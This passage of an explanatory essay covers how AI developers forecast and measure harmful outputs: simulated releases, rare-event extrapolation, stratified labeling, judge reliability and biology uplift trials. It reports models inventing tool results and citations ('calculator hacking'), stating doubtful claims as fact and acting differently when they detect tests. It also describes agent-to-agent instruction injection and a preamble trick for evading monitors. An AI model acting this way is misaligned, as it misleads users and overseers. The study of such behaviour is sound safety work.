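5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

The requests are a random sample of ordinary use, so they include the innocent ones that an input classifier would let through. The old model received the same requests, so any difference between the two models comes from their answers.

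Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and others were forms of deception, such as inventing search results. They left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the rates don't cover the whole product.

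Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the three, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

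Predicting which misbehaviours will become more common is a harder test for the simulation. The team compared the simulation with prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models fail. Across nine categories of disallowed content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

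Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism. None of the models gave a bad answer to any extremism prompt, so these prompts couldn't show a change, even though the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. A set of risky requests can be very useful for finding weaknesses, but it covers only the kinds of request that someone thought to include.

Realistic conversations also help because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled about 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests rather than real use, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

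### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better).

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be. Still, a safety team cares most about large changes, and assuming no change can never predict one.

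The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
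| Stating as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, false claims about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The overall result depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours, because the scoring rule gives them the most weight. Without the row on stating doubtful things as fact, the simulation would have come out ahead on average.

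The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.4 uses its web search tool to do a calculation and then behaves as though it had searched the web. The user may believe that the answer rests on a source when it doesn't. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 lists the behaviour among its tests for deception, as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied that calculator hacking would fall by about 85% from the previous model's rate, but it tripled. Calculator hacking does little harm, but if the simulation had been equally wrong about help with weapons, the company might have released a dangerous model with false confidence. Input risk wouldn't have given a better warning of calculator hacking, since people presumably trigger it with ordinary questions that contain nothing to flag.

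To find the cause of the errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of real GPT-5.4 conversations. Because both the model and the requests matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as its tools or the software that generates answers. Differences in the environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main problem was using different software from the live product, and it has since fixed this.

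Between the two releases in the experiment, changes in what people asked caused smaller forecasting errors than differences in how the same model ran. An input classifier can detect only the changes in what people asked.

The simulation did better at discovering calculator hacking than at forecasting it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it. When the team later audited a simulated release of that model, they found it, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. This is one fairly common misbehaviour, so it's limited evidence that an audit would find others.

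There are two more reasons for caution about the good results. The same graders produced the forecasts and the real rates, so both would miss any kind of harm that the graders consistently overlook. The team also changed its method after GPT-5.4's release, although it fixed the new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. OpenAI's forecast, published with the model, was that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. The later count was 63 per 100,000.

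### Agents and outside researchers

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Running an unreleased agent on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

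They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time with a basic imitator and 49.5% of the time with all the extra information, about the rate expected from guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

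Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversation logs, but they can make rougher forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversation openings per model missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, a modest result but clearly better than guessing.

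### Outputs too rare to find by sampling

If a catastrophic answer occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million will probably miss it. Two other methods get more information from each request by estimating the probability of a harmful answer, instead of generating one answer and recording whether it was harmful.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. For a request x and a behaviour B, it is

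p(x) = Pr(the model's answer to x shows B).

If a model refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000, the request's elicitation probability is 0.0001. A normal test would almost certainly record a refusal, as it would if the probability were zero. But a product that receives a billion requests will get many like this one, and a few that are much more likely to get a harmful answer. Those few often account for most of the danger, so researchers working with Anthropic forecast how dangerous the worst request will be.

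Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 requests can estimate Q(100) and perhaps Q(1,000), but a company needs to know Q(100,000) or beyond. To extrapolate, the researchers first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of requests that score above t should fall roughly in a straight line:

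log Pr(ψ > t) ≈ a·t + b, with a negative.

Setting the left side to log(1/n) and solving for t gives the score that one request in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants that depend on a and b. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend it.

Suppose, for example, that the one-in-100 request has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 request has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, and by the formula it shrinks by the same quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 4.5 at one in 10,000 and about 3.4 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting a harmful answer, even though a test of 1,000 requests would probably have found no harmful answers.

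The main experiment used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used a small set of these requests to forecast the worst of a larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for safety than those that are too high. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

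A company can still use an estimate that is off by a factor of ten to tell whether to expect one failure a year or one an hour. A more serious problem is that, to save computation, the researchers mostly measured success as the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This understates the danger, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated 100 to 500 answers to each request and checked each one for a telltale keyword. The highest probabilities still followed the expected pattern in many cases, though not all.

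The method also assumes that future requests will come from the same source as the test requests. People who want to misuse a model can change their approach when it refuses, and the study didn't test this. The study extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but a company that tests a thousand requests and receives a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

### Estimating the risk of a single request

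Calculating the probability of one sentence takes little compute, unlike generating thousands of answers to every request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with far fewer samples.

They first showed how much a normal test misses. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74.0% produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

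Their method uses importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They collect answers from the unsafe version, where harmful ones are common, and correct for the fact that the original model would rarely have given them. For a request c and k sampled answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

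(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c).

Here h is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model gives that exact answer, and q is the same probability for the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. If the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to give each of these harmful answers, each gets a weight of 0.0002. The weights sum to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 answers from the original model instead, there is a 95% chance that none are harmful.

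In practice, the unsafe version must give the same sorts of harmful answers as the original model. If the two models differ too much, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable, so Angell and colleagues look for the mildest change that works well. They can also blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

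They then used the method to measure the effect of wording by having another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". An input classifier would surely, and correctly, score both requests as harmful, but no sensible score could reflect a two-million-fold difference in the model's chance of answering harmfully.

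This example is the most harmful of 25 versions, so most rewordings have less effect. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which developers have but outside auditors of a closed model don't. The tests covered only single requests to small models that don't reason before answering. An agent that works for hours would be much harder to analyse this way.

The two methods can be combined by replacing the one-sentence probabilities in the forecast with the estimates for single requests. Angell and colleagues tried a version of this on their rephrased requests. Estimates from 30% of the requests predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well, but both groups included rewordings of the same original requests, which probably made the task easier.

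### Using input risk to choose what to label

Most companies can't label 700,000 answers or build an unsafe copy of their model, but many already run an input classifier. They can use its score to decide which answers to label. They would still report a rate of harmful outputs, but could estimate it with fewer labels. For very rare harms, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias.

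Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The company divides its traffic into groups, or strata, takes a random sample from each and weights the results by the size of the group. With two strata, the estimated rate of harmful answers is

W₁p₁ + W₀p₀,

where W₁ and W₀ are the shares of traffic that the classifier does and doesn't flag, and p₁ and p₀ are the rates of harmful answers in the two samples. With n₁ and n₀ labels, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

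√[W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₀²p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀].

In an invented example, the classifier flags 2% of requests, and 7% of those get harmful answers. Of the other 98%, 0.02% get harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers is 0.02 × 7% + 0.98 × 0.02%, or about 0.16%. The company can afford 10,000 labels.

| How the company uses its labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Average estimate | Standard error, in percentage points |
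|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all traffic | about 200 | about 9,800 | 0.16% | 0.040 |
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.021 |
| Best possible split | 2,700 | 7,300 | 0.16% | 0.019 |
| Flagged traffic only | 10,000 | 0 | 0.14% | 0.005 |

The even split nearly halves the standard error. A random sample would need about 36,500 labels to be as precise. If a new model halved the rate of harmful answers in both strata, and the company labelled 10,000 answers from each model, it would have about an 88% chance of detecting the improvement with an even split and about 37% with random samples.

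Reviewing only flagged traffic underestimates harm, even though it looks like the most precise design in the table. It misses the harmful answers to unflagged requests, which are 12% of all harmful answers, and labeling more flagged traffic can't correct this. A steady 12% might be tolerable, but if the rate among unflagged requests were 0.2% instead of 0.02%, the review would miss 58% of harmful answers and its results would look exactly the same.

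The best split puts most of the labels on unflagged requests, even though harm is rare there, because this stratum is 49 times as large as the flagged one and a small error in its rate has a big effect on the total. Reviewers who want to find as many harmful answers as possible should read flagged conversations, but to measure the total they should spend much of their time on conversations that look harmless.

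With this method, a bad classifier wastes labels but doesn't bias the result. If the classifier flagged 2% of requests at random, the even split would still give the right answer on average, but its standard error would be 0.055 points, larger than that of a simple random sample. If the same company reported input risk instead of harmful outputs, a bad classifier would make the report worthless.

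Stratified sampling can also expose the surrogate paradox. In the earlier example of a warning that made people reword their requests, flagged requests halved while the rate of harmful answers to unflagged requests rose from 0.1% to 0.41%. If the company labelled 5,000 answers to unflagged requests from each period, it would expect to find about 5 harmful ones before the warning and about 20 after it.

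The design is weaker when harm in the unflagged stratum is extremely rare. At a rate of 0.02%, a sample of 5,000 contains one harmful answer on average but has a 37% chance of containing none. The formula would then give an estimate of zero harm from unflagged requests, with no uncertainty. An exact calculation is safer, since finding no harmful answers in 5,000 is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.06%, which would account for more than a third of the 0.16% total. The company can reduce this problem by dividing its traffic into more strata, such as low, medium and high scores, and labeling more of the doubtful cases just below the threshold.

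The saving is even larger before a release. A company can score a million old requests with the input classifier, choose 10,000 of them, and have the new model answer only those. It must then weight the results by the shares of flagged and unflagged requests in the full million.

### Reading less of each answer, or judging fewer answers

A company can also save money by having its judge read only the start of each answer. Mishra and colleagues gave their five retrained classifiers the first 10% of each answer, then the first 20%, and so on. With 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer AUPRC. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose the most, from 0.05 with the prompt alone to 0.78 with 30% of the answer and 0.885 with all of it. For the other four, most of the gain came from the first 10%, which makes sense because a refusal usually begins in the first sentence.

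If a company generated and judged only the first third of each answer, it could cover about three times as many answers for the same money. In the example above, a random sample of 30,000 would have a standard error of 0.023 points instead of 0.040 if the labels were as accurate. Labels based on partial answers would be somewhat less accurate, so the real gain would be smaller.

The opening of an answer is also a surrogate for the whole answer, but it's better than input risk because it changes with the model. One of the two chatbots that received the question about a phone's PIN would open with a refusal, and the other with instructions. Like other surrogates, though, the opening can mislead. If a company trained its model to start every answer with a warning, the openings might look safer even if the rest of the answers were no safer. Mishra and colleagues note that an attacker could also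 ask for a harmless preamble to delay the harmful part.

Their experiment didn't test a working monitor, so they didn't measure how many safe answers one would cut off or how much harmful text users would see before it stopped an answer. A live monitor also couldn't check at the 30% mark, because the answer's full length isn't yet known, so it would have to check after fixed numbers of words. However, the classifiers were trained only on complete answers, and ones trained on partial answers might do better.

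Sending only some cases to the judge also saves money. Li and colleagues tested this by using their earlier probes to score every case and sending only a selected share to an expensive panel of judges. When the panel handled 35% of the cases, the combined system kept 99% of the AUROC that the panel achieved by handling all of them.

This apparent saving of nearly two thirds with almost no loss in AUROC is probably too optimistic. The researchers chose both the probe and the 35% figure after seeing the results on the same data. A high AUROC was also easy to keep, because in the same scenario the probes alone averaged 0.83 at predicting unsafe responses, about 99% of the judges' 0.84. If those averages apply to the routing test, it shows very little about what the judges added.

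The actual saving in computation is also uncertain. In a separate timing test, running the probe took about 1.2% of the computation needed to generate an answer and judge it. Judging 35% of cases would then take about 36% as much computation as judging them all. But the timing test used a different judge from the accuracy test, and a product that has to answer every user would generate all the answers anyway, so it would save only on judging.

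AUROC is also the wrong measure if the aim is to count harmful answers. It reflects how well a system ranks cases overall, so a system could score highly while never sending one rare kind of harm to the judges. Li and colleagues treat the share of unsafe cases caught as a separate question, which they didn't answer in this experiment. A company using routing to measure harm would also need to send the judges a random sample of the cases the probe rates as safe, and weight them as in the stratified example.

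## What the harmful-output label leaves out

Stratified sampling and partial reading reduce the work of counting answers that a judge labels harmful. But the judge can be wrong, and even an answer correctly labeled harmful may never hurt anyone. Someone who asks how to make a poison might get correct instructions and do nothing with them. A harmful output is therefore a surrogate too, in the middle of a chain that runs from the request to the answer, to what a person can do with the answer, and then to injury.

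The best argument for using input risk is that, if input risk and the harmful-output label are both surrogates, a company might as well use the one that is easier to get right. Requests seem easier to label than answers.

### How reliable the labels are

Mishra and colleagues had two people and an AI judge label the same 1,050 answers. The two people agreed on 92.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.66, and the judge's kappa was 0.83 with one person and 0.67 with the other. This agreement is fairly good, but the number of harmful answers is still very uncertain, since one person marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. The 92.6% agreement implies that about 93 answers were marked harmful by both people and about 171 by at least one, so the two disagreed on nearly half of the answers that either considered harmful.

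Hu and colleagues compared AI graders with human labels on both prompts and responses. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.866 on prompts but only 0.312 on responses, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had 0.813 on prompts and 0.352 on responses.

Part of this gap arises because harm is much rarer in responses than in prompts. Each text had four labels, one for each kind of harm, and the published counts imply that people marked 854 of the 5,000 prompt labels as harmful but only 146 of the 5,000 response labels. GPT-5 raised false alarms at nearly the same rate on both, 4.1% for prompts and 4.8% for responses. If it had graded responses as accurately as prompts, its F1 would have fallen to about 0.56 anyway. The rest of the drop is a real loss of accuracy, since GPT-5 found 92% of the harm in prompts but only 48% of the harm in responses.

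Hu and colleagues had AI models sort GPT-5's 329 errors in grading responses by cause. In 47% of them, the response had an educational or explanatory framing, and in another 44%, GPT-5 reacted to words that sound harmful out of context. An answer that explains why a drug is dangerous uses many of the same words as one that recommends it. Adding labelled examples to GPT-5's instructions raised its F1 to at most 0.345.

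These errors also cast doubt on the six-model comparison described earlier, which used the same grader, GPT-5. In that comparison, input risk failed to predict harmful responses from gpt-oss-120b. On the human-labelled data, GPT-5 wrongly marked 233 of 1,250 responses as harmful. It may have made the same mistake with many of the gpt-oss-120b responses it marked as harmful after safe prompts, so input risk may predict that model's harmful responses better than the comparison suggested.

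Graders can also disagree because they use different definitions of harm. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, call an answer harmful only if it contains unsafe content that addresses the request and would help someone carry it out. For each harmful request, they collected four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. The harmless ones included safe answers such as refusals, irrelevant answers to some other harmful question, and useless answers such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide. They tested about 20 metrics and judges. A metric earned half credit for scoring all four harmful answers above the safe ones, and full credit if it also scored them above the irrelevant and useless ones.

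A variant of ROUGE scored highest, at 0.823 out of 1. ROUGE is an old measure that counts how many words from a reference text reappear in the answer. The best judge based on a language model scored 0.750, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.392, and searching for refusal phrases scored close to zero. ROUGE isn't much help in practice because it needs an example of a harmful answer to every request, and nobody has those for live traffic.

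The judges that gave GPT-4o written instructions scored harmful answers above refusals at least 94% of the time. They did much worse on empty promises. One judge gave these an average of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it was instructed to treat them as safe. When the request was for help stealing a neighbour's puppy, it scored the empty promise higher than an answer that described real methods. An AI judge can therefore count how often a model complies, but it is less reliable at judging whether the compliance would help anyone.

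### Accurate labels for the wrong thing

Output labels are clearly imperfect, but in Hu and colleagues' data, even perfect labels on the requests would predict harmful responses less well than GPT-5's labels on the responses. Suppose an input classifier reproduced the human labels on the prompts perfectly, and a company used its labels to predict the human labels on the responses. Of the 854 harmful prompt labels, 102 went with the same kind of harm in the response. That gives a precision of 12%, a recall of 70% and an F1 of 0.20. GPT-5 graded the responses poorly, but its F1 was higher, at 0.31.

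The perfect prompt labels caught more of the harm, 70% compared with 48%, which supports using them to choose what to review. But they are much worse for counting harm. They would give a count of 854 cases when there were 146, while GPT-5 would give about 303. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, the prompt label also agreed weakly with the three sets of response labels, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.27, far below the 0.66 to 0.83 among the people and the judge.

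*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows that, in general, no level of accuracy on a proxy label guarantees any accuracy on the outcome it stands in for. Suppose a detector uses a surface feature of a text, and its developers test it against a proxy label correlated with the same feature. If the proxy label sometimes differs from the outcome they care about, the test has what Xiao calls criterion contamination. Tests of input classifiers often fit this description, because the classifier uses the wording of a request, the proxy label records whether the request looks harmful, and the outcome is a harmful answer.

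The proof is short. Let the detector's score be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the proxy label be "harmful" whenever the score is above 0.5. The detector then has a perfect AUROC of 1 on the proxy. Now let the real outcome match the proxy label with probability a, regardless of the exact score. Pick one case that is really harmful and one that is really safe:

- With probability a², the harmful case has a score above 0.5 and the safe one has a score below it, so the detector ranks them correctly.
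- With probability 2a(1 − a), both scores are on the same side of 0.5, and the detector is right half the time.
- Otherwise the detector ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUROC for the real outcome is therefore a² + a(1 − a) = a, which can take any value from 0 to 1. A classifier that scores perfectly on the proxy can predict the real outcome well, do no better than guessing, or rank every pair in the wrong order.

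Real input classifiers are far from the worst case, since harmful requests usually get more harmful answers. But only outcome labels on the same cases can show how well accuracy on the proxy carries over to the outcome. For example, the Gemma probe described earlier was perfect on requests but much weaker on responses.

Xiao also tested a real detector called DonkeyRail, which looks for malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. It measures how closely an agent's reply resembles the emails the agent has read. On its original test data, where the "infected" label depended on a fixed phrase, its AUROC was 0.998. Xiao planted an instruction to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. A reply counted as infectious only if the next two agents both did the sum with new ticket numbers. With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, 19 of 72 replies were infectious. DonkeyRail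 missed eight of them and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, nearly all of which quoted or reused text at the user's request.

This was one harmless piece of arithmetic, and the two tests used different data, so the label alone may not explain the whole drop in performance. But DonkeyRail reads outputs, so classifying outputs instead of requests doesn't prevent criterion contamination. The label also has to reflect what the output does.

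### When the judge favours one version

Most safety decisions compare two versions of a system, and a judge's mistakes matter less in a comparison if they affect both versions equally. Schultzberg works out when this is true. Let p₀ and p₁ be the true shares of good answers from the old and new versions. The judge passes a share Se of the good answers and fails a share Sp of the bad ones. The share it passes for a version with true quality p is

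Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p).

If Se and Sp are the same for both versions, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

measured effect = (Se + Sp − 1) · (p₁ − p₀).

The judge's errors only shrink the measured effect, without changing its direction. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gain of 2 points is measured as 1.7 points. GPT-5's grading of responses, with a recall of 48% and a false alarm rate of 4.8%, would shrink a true change in harm to about 43% of its size. The company could correct for this by dividing the measured change by 0.43.

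The result changes if the judge treats the versions differently. Write Se₀ and Sp₀ for its accuracy on the old version and Se₁ and Sp₁ for its accuracy on the new one. Then

measured effect = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) · (p₁ − p₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀) · p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) · (1 − p₁).

Suppose the share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%, but the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers instead of 90%. The first term is still 1.7 points, the second is −0.03 × 65, or −1.95 points, and the third is zero. The company measures a loss of 0.25 points even though the new version is 2 points better. Collecting more answers would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

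The measured rates of rare harms are even more sensitive to this. Suppose a new model halves the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% by explaining dangers where the old model refused. In Hu and colleagues' data, the grader made errors on such explanations. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from both models but its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the measured rate of harm rises from 1.89% to 1.94% even though the true rate has halved.

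Schultzberg's remedy is to have people label samples from both versions. In this example they could start with the answers that the judge flagged. Out of 10,000 answers from each model, the judge would flag about 189 from the old one and 194 from the new one. People who read all 383 would find about 90 harmful answers from the old model and 45 from the new one, and the halving would be obvious. (They would also need to check some unflagged answers, in case the judge misses more harm in one model than in the other.)

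Unequal errors can't distort the measured gain by more than the larger of the two differences in accuracy. If people have shown that the judge's Se and Sp each differ by at most three points between versions, a measured gain of more than three points must be real.

An input classifier gives both versions of a model the same score on the same requests, so it misses any difference in how harmful their outputs are, however large. Input labels are more accurate than output labels, but that can't make up for measuring the wrong thing when comparing two models.

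### From a harmful answer to a capable person

A perfect judge would still leave the rest of the chain unmeasured. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. They call this harmful capability uplift and define it as a ratio,

U = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it.

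People in the comparison group can still use search engines and other ordinary tools, because a model that only repeats what a search would find adds little danger. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether people contribute anything or just pass on its answers. If people can't do the task at all without the AI but can with it, U is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that needs the closest scrutiny.

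They want these studies to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one. They also advise against relying only on strict corrections for multiple tests, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. One weakness of the ratio U is that it ignores the starting success rate, so a rise from one in a million to five in a million gives the same U as a rise from 10% to 50%.

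*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic trial so far, run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the summer of 2025, Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was completing three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

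Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

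The models may still have helped. So few people finished that detecting even a doubling of the completion rate would have taken about 320 people in each group. But the trial is fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift from the models of mid-2025.

Computer-based tests gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The two studies tested different people on different tasks, so their ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who predicted laboratory success from the computer-based result would probably have greatly overestimated it.

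A lack of manual skill, which text can't teach, seems to be only part of the explanation, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, 56 people in the AI group had appeared to choose the right materials, but only 29 of them had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so counting all 56 made poor manual skill look like a bigger cause of failure than it was.

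So a model can comply with a dangerous request without helping, and AI judges find this case the hardest to recognise. The danger of a harmful answer therefore also depends on how competent the model is. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Suppose an old model gives 1,000 harmful answers a month, of which 10% are correct enough to use, and its replacement gives 500, of which 60% are. Harmful outputs fall by half, but usable ones rise from 100 to 300, so the surrogate paradox also occurs between harmful outputs and usable ones.

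In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had 527 non-experts plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. They judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed what Gupta and colleagues call material uplift.

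Uplift counted as material only if the improvement was statistically significant after correction, amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. The chemical plans did improve in some ways on revision, so the contrast with the radiological result is probably less sharp than a simple yes and no. The contrast still suggests that expert-level answers are a poor guide to how much a model adds to what people can already do. Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters in response to the radiological result, and the retrained model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

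Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists' ratings are also a surrogate. Expert opinion is almost the only evidence for the last link, from capability to injury. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters and specialists about the Active Site trial. Respondents associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, most of the uplift does not lead to extra outbreaks, perhaps because few people want to cause one.

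### Where each decision should stop

For most decisions about a model or a filter, a company should measure outputs rather than injuries, even though outputs are only a surrogate for injuries. A model affects the world only through what it writes and does, so once we know exactly what a user asked and what the system returned, it shouldn't matter which model produced the output. In Prentice's terms, the full output captures the effect of a change of model on injury, just as the full request captures the effect of a warning that acts only on users.

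The label "harmful" can fail because it is much cruder than the full output. For example, a correct recipe and a useless one may get the same label. A company can fix much of this by recording more about each answer, such as how severe the harm is and whether the instructions would work.

A developer can also control and observe its model's outputs. It can compare two models' answers to the same requests within days. It rarely learns what people do with the answers, and injuries also depend on police, doctors, other websites and many other factors unrelated to the model. By the time an injury rate changed measurably, the company would have replaced the model several times.

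Whether a new model needs special safeguards in a field such as biology depends on what it adds to what people can already do, which its answers alone can't show. When a trial is feasible, the decision should be based on measured capability uplift. But the Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results appeared six months later, when newer models were already available. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that long trials don't fit commercial release schedules and recommends running them about every six months to check the faster tests. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores in the meantime, but this would add another surrogate that needs its own validation.

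Governments judging a law or an age limit should try to measure injuries, because such rules can send people to another service, and the original service's outputs won't include the answers they get there. Common harms such as fraud or self-harm may produce enough cases to count, but deliberate disease outbreaks are too rare, so governments have to rely on uplift studies and forecasts for them.
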